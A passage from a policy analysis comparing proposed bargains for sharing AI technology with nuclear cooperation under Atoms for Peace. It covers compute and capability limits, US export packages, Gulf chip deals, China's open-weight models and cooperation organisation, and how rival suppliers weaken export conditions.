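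A country has to physically change reactor fuel to turn it into bomb material, and the change leaves traces. Users can move a general AI model from civil to military work without changing its weights, by giving it different data and instructions and connecting it to different equipment. A supplier of chips or downloadable weights does not see these changes.

### Amount of training compute

Chips are the part of an AI system most like uranium, because inspectors can count them. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues that, with enough preparation, checking rules on training runs that use very large numbers of specialised chips need be no harder than the checks governments accepted in nuclear arms control. A limit on training compute would catch an attempt to build a leading model from scratch, which takes thousands of chips working for months.

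It would miss most of what a military might do with a model that already exists. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed on average. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would need about 290 days for a very large training run of 10^26 operations, but only about seven hours to adapt an existing model using 10^23 operations.

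A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per model parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. An operator could therefore use 10^23 operations to train a model of 70 billion parameters on roughly 240 billion further tokens, which is a very thorough adaptation. A lighter adaptation might need 10^21 operations. The table shows how long the work would take on the whole data centre, on 1 per cent of it, and on 16 chips.

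| Job | Operations | 10,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a very large model | 10^26 | 290 days | 79 years | 495 years |
| Adapt a model thoroughly | 10^23 | 7 hours | 29 days | 6 months |
| Adapt a model lightly | 10^21 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 43 hours |

The operator of a civil data centre could therefore set aside 1 per cent of its chips for a month and adapt a model thoroughly for military work, while the rest served civilian customers as before. Even 16 chips can be useful. According to McFaul and Bresnick, a Chinese military laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100s, advanced chips under US export controls, in May 2025 for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, using DeepSeek and Alibaba models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters.

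A small share of a civil enrichment plant's capacity is dangerous too. On Holdren's figures, a plant that serves one large reactor does about 146,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. Turning 5 per cent fuel into 25 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium takes 1,450 SWU, or 1 per cent of that. But the country would also have to use up about 490 kilograms of fuel, and inspectors who weighed the stock could find it missing. A data centre uses up no chips when it does military work, so counting them afterwards would not reveal it.

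A limit on training would not restrict the use of finished models. Smaller models would also fall below it. Chinese researchers cited by the Jamestown Foundation say that DeepSeek is about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and can run on small platforms such as drones. The limit would need regular revision, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. It would also apply to every large civilian model, because the arithmetic is the same for civilian and military customers.

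### Measured dangerous capabilities

A supplier could instead test what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a well-defended network or help someone make a chemical weapon. Baker gives the example of a rule halting training once a model's offensive cyber skills reach a set level on an agreed test. Such a rule would track the danger more closely than a limit on compute. It would stop the training of a small model that had become very good at attacking networks, which a compute limit would miss, and would allow the training of a large model with no dangerous skills.

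Many military uses of AI require no dangerous capabilities. A model that translates intercepted messages or plans ammunition deliveries has abilities that any trading company would want, so no test for harmful capabilities would single it out. Dangerous capabilities are also often valuable to civilians. Klyman and Piliero point out that a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. A model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or an intruder exploit them.

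Test results for an AI model can also go out of date after export, whereas uranium does not become more enriched in storage. Fine-tuning can add a skill, and new tools or secret data can make the same weights far more useful to an army. The supplier's tests would have covered the model but not the larger system in which the recipient uses it.

### Type of user

Export controls often depend on who the buyer is. Checking the buyer would catch a military unit that openly orders restricted chips, without requiring the supplier to understand every possible use. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's two models applied this approach bluntly, sorting users by nationality. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that controls have historically worked far less well on digital goods than on physical ones.

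Civilian buyers can also supply the military. The Jamestown Foundation examined Chinese military contracts for DeepSeek-based tools and found that private companies had won most of them. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that some research institutions with no well-documented defence links had also won contracts for AI products with clear military uses. The military can also rent computing power. McFaul and Bresnick report that in July 2024 a Chinese military unit sought 10 million core hours of supercomputer time (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour) from a supplier able to provide advanced Nvidia chips.

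An AI chip can contribute to a military system without ever being diverted from a civilian laboratory, if the laboratory publishes or sells the model it trains on the chip. McFaul and Bresnick say that many of the commercial models the Chinese military is adopting, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips.

A strict rule against military users would also block harmless work. Most of the 1.5 million people using GenAI.mil are probably not choosing targets, and an allied government might reasonably object if its army could not use an AI tool to fill in travel forms.

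### Terms of use

A contract can prohibit specific uses, even within military work. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about such limits. The company held a $200 million contract that included classified work, and it sought guarantees that the Pentagon would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Such terms permit uses like translation and logistics while forbidding those the supplier fears most.

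The Pentagon refused the restrictions and designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. Hours later, Central Command used Claude in the strikes on Tehran, The Soufan Center reports. OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026). The supplier's refusal therefore inconvenienced the buyer somewhat but did not deprive it of a capable model. A supplier facing a foreign government would have less help from the courts and might see less of what the model was doing.

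Terms are even weaker for downloadable weights. *Artificial Eyes*, by the security company Recorded Future, judges it very likely that the foreign models the Chinese military has used for intelligence work include some from Meta and OpenAI. Even a clear prohibition leaves room for argument over its wording. India and the United States disagreed for years about whether a nuclear explosion could be "peaceful", and governments could disagree for just as long about how much human involvement stops a weapon from being "fully autonomous".

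### A bomb or an advantage

Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and found that critics of nuclear comparisons often say AI is a general-purpose technology while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. For a bargain to share AI, the closer comparison is with reactors, isotopes and training, which also have many uses. But the military end of nuclear technology is unusually distinct, because a country cannot make a bomb until it has enough material for an explosive chain reaction, however much it has spent. If it is just short of that amount, one more batch of uranium can be enough.

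AI more often makes an army somewhat better at things it already does. Armies translated documents and chose targets long before language models existed. Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University interviewed by Fortune, thinks the speed and volume of the Iran strikes would have made them impossible or almost impossible to conduct in the same way without AI. That is one academic's judgement, and speed and volume are differences of degree.

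This makes a single breach less alarming than in the nuclear case. Sixteen diverted chips will not transform the balance between two countries, whereas 25 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium might. It also makes breaches harder to punish. No single breach may seem serious enough to justify cutting off hospitals and universities that use the same service, so a recipient could gain a large advantage through many small breaches.

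The supplier may also never stop worrying, because AI's advantages, unlike those of nuclear weapons, do not plateau, according to Klyman and Piliero. A country with enough nuclear warheads to deter an attack gains little from building more, but a country with a good model still wants a better one. Some misuse of AI may still have a threshold. A model either gives a terrorist enough help to make a working neurotoxin or it does not, and in such cases testing the model's capabilities is a better guide than counting chips.

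### Intent and scale of harm

Even exact measurements of a nuclear plant leave its purpose uncertain. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran's centrifuges could do between 60,000 and 100,000 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year. Its one power reactor, which gets its fuel from Russia, needs about 150,000. The centrifuges therefore couldn't supply the reactor, but in theory they could enrich enough uranium for at least six simple bombs a year. Holdren thinks Iran most likely wanted the option of a weapon, insurance in case Russia stopped supplying fuel, and a start on fuelling future reactors, all of which are consistent with that capacity.

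Purpose is even harder to infer from equipment in AI than in nuclear technology. A company that trains a model to recognise vehicles in satellite images may want to study traffic, sell the model to an army, or both, and its data centre would look the same in each case.

The size of the possible harm is also much less certain with AI. Physicists can estimate that a simple bomb with 20 to 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent would explode with the force of 10 to 15 kilotons of TNT. Nobody can give a similar figure for a thousand AI chips, which might save clerks time in one country but help cause a blackout in another that has skilled hackers and a list of vulnerable power stations.

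## What the United States offers

Since 2025 the US government has promoted AI exports mainly by helping American companies sell abroad. It asks those companies for detailed information but asks little of the governments whose countries receive the technology. Under Atoms for Peace, a recipient government normally had to promise peaceful use before a reactor left the United States.

### From country tiers to export packages

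The Biden administration had planned something closer to the nuclear bargain. On 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office, it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, better known as the diffusion rule. The rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy almost freely, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy practically nothing. Most other countries were in the middle tier, each capped at roughly 50,000 chips through 2027. They could double their caps by signing an agreement with Washington on matters such as export controls and technology security. Large cloud companies that met American security standards had separate allowances.

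The offer to double the cap was a sharing bargain, because a government would have accepted limits in return for more chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, describe the rule as an attempt to balance control over the technology, promotion of American products and leverage for deals with other countries. Their article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, recommends keeping some form of tiers but treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, and using chips as leverage with "geopolitical swing states". They warn that too much control would shut American companies out of major markets and could endanger the US lead in AI.

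The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November regulation that also introduced new chip licences, formally rescinded the rule and confirmed that the government had never enforced it.

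Deals with individual governments and an export promotion programme replaced the tiers. President Trump set up the programme through Executive Order 14320, signed on 23 July 2025. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to launch it, and the department announced the launch on the last day, 21 October, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The programme then moved more slowly. The International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* list a 17 November extension of the consultation with industry, made at companies' request. The U.S. Department of Commerce issued the call for proposals on 16 March 2026, in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused.

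American official texts now use "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The American AI Exports Program is therefore now called the American SI Exports Program.

### How a package is put together

The Federal Register (2026) published the detailed rules on 10 April. Companies apply as a consortium, which can have any number of members and needs no particular legal form. An American company with international experience, the "anchor member", leads the bid. The consortium must cover all five layers of the AI stack, and the company that supplies the most by value in each layer has to be a member.

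A consortium can propose what the rules call a "pre-set" package without having a customer. The consortium names a target country or region, describes the foreign competition there and explains how the package would serve American interests. If the Commerce Department approves the package, it goes on a menu that American officials can show to any interested government or company.

A package gets a presumption in its favour if at least 51 per cent of the value of its hardware comes from American manufacturing. Some consortia may find this difficult because Taiwanese factories still make many of the most advanced chips. The United States can still approve a package that misses the threshold or reject one that meets it.

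Models normally need an owner that is at least 51 per cent American. An open-weight model from elsewhere can qualify if an American company handles its deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. A consortium could therefore build its package on a European open-weight model, but not on a Chinese one, because the rules exclude models from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China. Companies from those countries also cannot take part as members, subcontractors or local partners. The applicant must disclose any hardware in the package that comes from a Chinese supplier outside the consortium.

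Applicants must also describe how they will protect the system and comply with export controls, but the department accepts that they may not yet know who the end users will be. The government can therefore back a package before anyone has checked who will use it. That check comes later, if an export needs a licence.

The Commerce Department makes the decision after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. It does not score or rank applications, and it has set no limit on the number it will approve. Officials consider national security, cybersecurity and the goals of the executive order. They generally see a stronger case when a buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. Their listed considerations do not include the recipient's need, whereas Eisenhower's speech singled out regions short of electricity.

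Approval brings introductions to foreign officials, a place at promotional events, priority in licence reviews and referrals to government lenders. It does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale.

### Seventy-eight applications and 33 packages

Companies submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Under the published timetable, a complete application filed on the last day was due an answer by about 19 September. The Commerce Department named its first 33 packages on 16 November, roughly two months after that date.

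The American software company Salesforce is among the 33 groups the United States picked to export "Super Intelligence" (SI). Its package combines its cloud service, data-management tools from Informatica, models from Salesforce and other developers, and a platform for running AI agents (Stan, 2026). The head of Salesforce's government cloud business leads the bid. Another successful applicant, Armada, describes itself as a "Sovereign SI Infrastructure company" (Armada, 2026), a phrase aimed at governments that want AI systems under their own control.

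On 30 November the programme opened a second phase for companies pursuing a single deal. These companies do not have to offer the full stack. This makes the programme more useful to a buyer that already has a data centre and wants only models or applications, but it departs from the original idea of exporting complete American systems. A recipient that buys one layer from the United States can still buy the others from China.

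### Offers to developing states

At an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States made offers that developing states could use, including financing through the World Bank and other channels, a technology corps within the Peace Corps (the American overseas volunteer service), and a role for partner countries' own firms in American packages.

Financing may matter most to the poorest recipients. A national data centre costs far more than a subscription to a hosted model, much as a power station costs far more than a research reactor. The April rules let a consortium ask for direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and funding for feasibility studies. Each lending agency still applies its own standards, so the programme may refer a government with weak credit to a lender that turns it down.

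The technology corps resembles the reactor school at Argonne, except that it sends teachers abroad instead of bringing students to the United States. Like the school, it would teach lasting skills, but volunteers who help a health ministry use an AI system are unlikely to teach anything dangerous.

The April rules also let any foreign company from outside the countries of concern join a consortium as an ordinary member. In exceptional cases, a "National Champion Enterprise" can provide the models or the largest share of the hardware, if American officials decide that this serves the US national interest. A company can have this status only in packages for its home country. An Indian developer could put its own model at the centre of an American package for India, but not of a package for Kenya. This lets a partner build up a domestic company without creating a new competitor in the markets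 where American firms hope to sell.

### The Gulf data-centre deals

Washington has negotiated its big chip deals with Gulf states separately. In November 2025 it authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and HUMAIN, its Saudi counterpart. *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by iFynx, a software firm that works in the region, reports that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

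The Qatar deal of November 2026 is much larger. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) commits the department to authorising up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Under the diffusion rule, Qatar's cap would have been roughly 50,000 chips, or 100,000 if its government had signed an agreement. QAI's share is the same number of chips as the higher cap, but today's chips are more powerful, so each would have counted for more against the cap.

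The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026) reports that the two governments also signed a memorandum in Washington on critical minerals and rare earth elements. Access to uranium similarly influenced the choice of nuclear partners.

The Commerce Department has published only an outline of the security terms. They include requirements on physical access (normally, who can enter a data centre) and remote access (who can use its chips over the internet). "Know Your Customer" rules require checks on who is buying computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. But iFynx notes that the full rules are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether American officials may enter a Qatari site or how much the operators have to report.

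The published headings mostly concern intruders and customers, and none obviously limits what Qatar itself may do with QAI's 100,000 chips. If each chip had a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40 per cent of that, together they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The other 200,000 chips carry less risk of this kind because American companies will operate them.

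Some large chip sales in the region happen without a deal between governments. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026).

### Pax Silica

The United States also launched Pax Silica in December 2025, a group that brings together some of its partners to strengthen the supply chains behind AI, including those for semiconductors, critical minerals and energy. Japan signed its founding declaration that month and Qatar signed in January 2026. In August the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, as PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported.

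On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, also signed the San Francisco Declaration. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026) describes it as a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive and need protection. The declaration proposes five working groups on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience.

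Joining Pax Silica may help a country get chips. The United States announced the Qatar deal eight days after the declaration, and Qatar's state news agency linked the two governments' cooperation to the group. But the American announcement of the deal does not mention the group, so membership may only reflect a friendship that would have brought the chips anyway. The members' common understanding is also much weaker than the promises in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could lead to shared rules among suppliers and recipients, but so far the members have agreed mainly on what to protect from others.

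### The terms beside those of a nuclear agreement

In 1978, four years after India's nuclear test, Congress tightened the requirements for section 123 agreements, the nuclear cooperation agreements that began under Atoms for Peace. The table compares the terms that now apply to a country without nuclear weapons with those of the export programme and the Qatar deal.

| Term | Section 123 agreement | Export programme | Qatar chip deal |
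|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful-use pledge | Government promises no use for nuclear explosives or any military purpose | None | None in the published outline |
| Inspection | IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use | None in the recipient country; firms describe their own security and compliance measures | American monitoring of access and customer rules; methods unpublished |
| Retransfer consent | Government needs American consent to pass on supplied items | No government promise; firms must follow US export law | Customer and remote-access rules; any wider term unpublished |
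| Right of return | United States can demand items back after a nuclear test or an end to IAEA safeguards | None | None in the published outline |
| Termination | US law stops exports after a test or serious breach, unless the president grants a waiver | No agreement to end; Washington can refuse licences | Authorisations run through 2028; penalties for a breach unpublished |

In a section 123 agreement, the recipient government makes the promises. Some last as long as the supplied material stays in the country, even if the agreement ends. The government also needs American consent before it enriches supplied uranium or reprocesses the used fuel. A comparable rule for AI might require consent before a recipient fine-tunes a supplied model, but the April rules contain no such requirement.

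The export programme places its obligations on companies. Exporters have to show who owns them, describe their security measures and obey the conditions of any licence. American law also covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A foreign company that resells controlled chips without the required licence breaks that law, and Washington can punish it, but the company's government has made no promise that Washington could hold it to. Under the November 2026 chip rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face penalties, but they have not agreed to the rule.

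Qatar falls somewhere in between. Its government is a party to the deal, but the published outline does not make clear whether the government, QAI or the American operators must meet each requirement. So if QAI breaks a rule, Qatar might owe the United States an explanation, or it might be able to treat the breach as a private company's problem.

A peaceful-use pledge would also conflict with what the programme sells. The April rules list defence as an example application, alongside education, healthcare and agriculture, so a government can buy an American package partly for its army, with official American support. This is at least more realistic than asking for a pledge nobody could check, given how easily a general-purpose model can be switched between civil and military work. But it means the United States relies on choosing its customers well, since it has not asked them to limit what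 they do with the technology.

The table makes the nuclear bargain look somewhat better than it was at first, because it shows terms that were revised over decades. Early reactor deals, such as the one for India's CIRUS, came before the IAEA existed. By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security, whatever its limits, is already operating, and most of Qatar's chips have yet to arrive. American officials may also add conditions after a serious breach, as Congress did after India's test, although that would come too late for chips already delivered.

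For hosted models, Washington does not need a termination clause, as the 18-day suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed.

### Reasons for the programme and objections to it

Official statements give mostly commercial and strategic reasons for the exports. The April rules are meant to preserve American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. In a U.S. Department of Commerce announcement, William Kimmitt, the under secretary who runs the programme, said it would support well-paid American jobs. He also wants the next generation of AI infrastructure to use "American technology, standards, and values".

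Outside supporters make a similar case. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that American standards for using and developing AI will spread with the products. It also calls for rigorous and consistent security rules so that exports do not help adversaries. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, calls the programme essential because Chinese companies already market bundled AI systems.

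These arguments are mostly about who supplies the technology and whether a rival might steal it, with little about what a friendly recipient might do with it.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme risks approving deals that companies would pursue anyway, and that the government should treat it as economic statecraft. Their concern may apply to Salesforce, whose technology already supported government work in more than 30 countries before its package won approval. If a foreign ministry would have bought the same system without American diplomats, the United States has gained nothing from their help and has lost the chance to ask for something in return.

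Their objection is stronger for rich buyers than for poor ones. A Gulf state can pay for what it wants, so American financing changes little, but it badly needs American permission to import the chips. This gives Washington leverage, and it has used some of it to obtain security terms. A poorer country might buy an American system only if it comes with a loan, so the programme could make a difference there. Yet the April rules do not tie financing to any commitment by the recipient government. Of the priorities that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy identified in the diffusion rule, the export programme keeps promotion, leaves control to the licensing system, and makes little use of leverage.

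Other critics think Washington already expects too much of its partners. *America's AI Export Strategy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, argues that the United States should accept other countries' right to regulate and tax technology companies, provided they do not discriminate. Dismissing their concerns may push them towards Chinese suppliers. The two criticisms are compatible, since Washington could drop its objections to a partner's digital taxes and still insist that the partner stop restricted chips from leaving the country. A government may well accept a security condition more readily from a supplier that respects its laws.

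### From announcement to delivery

Before an announced chip deal can produce a working AI system, the government has to issue licences, a buyer has to place orders, and somebody has to build and power the data centres. Qatar's figure of 300,000 chips is a maximum, and iFynx found no confirmed sale by 7 December 2026. Qatar also has far fewer data centres than Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. If each chip needed about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, all 300,000 would draw roughly 600 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station.

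The 33 packages are at an even earlier stage, because none needed a buyer. Some may never lead to an export, and others may lead to sales that the government counts as successes but that would have happened without its help. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits official support with $383 billion of commercial deals in all industries between January 2025 and October 2026. That is more than five times the total for the same period under President Biden. The figure covers deals won. It does not show how much equipment reached customers or which deals depended on official help.

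Official documents are better evidence of the terms on offer where the government has published them. They cannot show how strictly American officials will apply the Gulf security rules, or whether a recipient will use its chips for hospitals, weapons research or both.

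## What China offers, and how rival suppliers weaken conditions

China's published AI plans place even fewer conditions on recipient governments than the American programme does. They include no peaceful-use pledge, no inspections and no rule against passing the technology on. Chinese companies also give away the weights of some of their best models, while the leading American developers mostly keep theirs on their own servers. If Washington wanted to attach conditions to its exports, it would be competing with a Chinese offer that has almost none.

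### The action plan and the Shanghai organisation

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) sets out the offer in 13 points. It calls for more data centres, computing power and clean electricity, and for shared datasets, joint laboratories, open-source software and training, with special attention to developing countries (the "Global South"). It also calls for safety measures, including risk assessments and ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse, but these are addressed to everyone and are not terms of supply. The plan suggests one limit by calling for an open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources, but it does not define which resources are sensitive.

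China's planning ministry and other departments issued another plan for international cooperation on AI in July 2026. The plan covers eight areas, including data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

The main new institution is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Iran, Vietnam, Sudan and Tanzania were among those that signed on 31 July (Center for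 Global AI Innovative Governance, Fudan University, 2026). By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation started, so WAICO has no projects to judge yet.

CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) lists three priorities: helping developing countries build AI skills and gain access to the technology, matching suppliers with buyers, and supporting the United Nations' role in AI governance. It adds that members remain free to work with others and that joining will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. A member could therefore also buy an American export package. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications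 authorities, also lists harmonising technical standards as a function. None of these accounts mentions inspectors. The IAEA's statute, by contrast, authorised inspections from the beginning, though the agency was slow to start them.

President Xi Jinping was more specific at the Shanghai conference, where he pledged 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries over five years, AI application centres with six regional bodies such as the African Union, and access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system (Xi 2026, *Full text*). Spread evenly over the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, the training comes to about 37 places each, or roughly seven a year. India sent people to the three American nuclear schools at about the same rate between 1955 and 1965. But a seminar may last only a few days, and a country's engineers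 can learn a great deal about AI without going abroad.

### Networks, data centres and scarce chips

China was building digital infrastructure abroad before it had an AI plan. It began promoting a "Digital Silk Road" in 2015, as part of the Belt and Road programme of foreign construction and lending. Chinese companies have since laid cables and built mobile networks, data centres and city surveillance systems in many developing countries. Senegal, for example, opened a national data centre in 2021 with a Chinese loan and equipment from Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment. Senegal's president ordered the government to move its data there to strengthen the country's digital sovereignty.

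A data centre for storing government records is much easier to supply than one for running advanced AI. Huawei designs Ascend AI chips and showed a large computing system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the Shanghai conference, according to Fortune (2026). But American export controls keep Chinese factories from buying the best chip-making machines, and China does not make enough advanced chips for its own companies. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* reports that in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang named an "insufficient supply of computing power and chips" as a bottleneck.

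A month earlier, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, had told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China. Kessler had reason to present the controls as effective, and Huawei's output may have grown since. Still, Qatar alone may now import up to 300,000 American chips through 2028.

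Malaysia is a small example of how this affects recipients. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install Huawei's Ascend chips in a national AI system, but the ministry withdrew the statement almost immediately. Washington had just warned companies around the world about using Ascend chips. Malaysia was also buying large numbers of Nvidia chips, which China could not have replaced.

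### What a downloaded model leaves the supplier

Open weights are the part of China's offer that requires no manufacturing. Anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and a recipient can run them on American chips. Kimi K3, among the largest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion parameters. When compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Ten Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, could just hold them, but a working system would need somewhat more memory. A ministry could therefore run one copy on two ordinary AI servers, though serving a whole population would take many more.

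A publisher can still write conditions into a licence. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, the licence prohibited military use "in any way". The following month DeepSeek released a stronger model, R1, under the standard MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. The change made little practical difference because DeepSeek could not see who was running V3 or for what purpose. The Chinese military's interest in DeepSeek's models also suggests that such a ban does little to restrain a determined user.

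Most of the terms in a nuclear cooperation agreement have no equivalent for a downloaded model. The supplier cannot inspect it, demand it back or stop the recipient from copying it for someone else. The supplier can only decline to publish the next version, which would withhold it from every country.

The models are capable enough for this to matter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

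Chinese companies may eventually stop publishing weights. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes speculation that rising training costs will push them towards closed models that earn more revenue. Xi nevertheless repeated China's commitment to open-source AI in July 2026. Even if the companies stopped, recipients would keep every model they had already downloaded.

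### Downloads and the capability gap

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) studies about 1,500 leading open models and finds that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. Its measures include downloads, performance, and the number of new models built from each model.

The size of China's lead in downloads of open models depends on how they are counted. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and American developers had 15.8 per cent, according to an analysis by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reported in The Decoder. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share at 41 per cent in the year to spring 2026, and also reports that models with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads. If the 41 per cent and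 the half were shares of the same total, American and European developers together would have less than a tenth, so the 41 per cent probably covers a narrower group of models.

Most downloads are also of small or old models. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date, and no model released in 2026 had reached the top 25 by August. Many small models do narrow jobs such as sorting text, and software often downloads the same one repeatedly. The number of new models built on Chinese ones is better evidence of serious use, because a developer has to choose a base model and train it further. Alibaba's Qwen family is now the most common base.

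Estimates of how far open models trail closed American ones have fallen to a few months. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many tests. The undated analysis *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares each record-setting open model with the earliest closed model that had the same score. It finds a gap of almost ten months in December 2024 and 3.4 months for the best open model at the time of writing. The smallest gap it records is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

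These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The gap also varies by skill, and Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says they are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

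A lag of three to seven months limits how long conditions on a closed model can keep a capability from a recipient. If the United States denies a government access to an American model today, that government can probably download a similar one within a year. It will still lack the newest American model, which may be what matters for some military uses.

### The arithmetic of a second offer

A recipient with only one possible supplier has to accept that supplier's conditions or do without. A second supplier limits how much the first can demand, even if the recipient never buys from the second.

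Suppose a government thinks an American AI system is worth $100 million to it and a Chinese one $80 million, and that both cost the same. If the Chinese system comes without conditions, the government will accept American conditions only if they are worth less than $20 million to avoid. That burden might include the cost of keeping records, the embarrassment of foreign inspectors and the loss of military uses. More generally, at equal prices:

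B = V₁ − V₂ + C

B is the heaviest burden the first supplier can impose, V₁ and V₂ are the values of the two systems to the recipient, and C is the burden of the rival's conditions. If the Chinese system improves until it is worth $95 million, B falls to $5 million. If the United States adds a loan that the recipient government values at $10 million, B rises by $10 million. If China imposes conditions with a burden of $15 million, the United States can impose $15 million more in conditions than before without losing the sale.

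Conditions are one of the terms a buyer weighs, so a supplier with better products or cheaper credit can still ask for some. In 1963, for example, India preferred an American offer with a better loan to French reactors without safeguards.

The values also differ by layer of the AI stack. For models, V₁ and V₂ are now close and C is about zero, so the United States can ask for very little. China has few advanced chips to sell abroad, so the recipient's alternative for chips is worth much less. Washington could therefore impose real conditions on a large data centre, even one that runs Chinese models. Its leverage would shrink if Chinese chip output grew, or if recipients needed fewer chips for the same work.

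### Soviet help in the 1950s

The Soviet Union became a rival nuclear supplier in January 1955, within 14 months of Eisenhower's speech, when it offered research reactors and training to China and four allies in eastern Europe. It later supplied small reactors to countries outside its bloc, including Egypt and Iraq. It presented this help as free of the controls that Washington attached. American officials were already worried about Soviet competition, which probably made them readier to overlook weak terms, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it supplied heavy water to India without the usual agreement.

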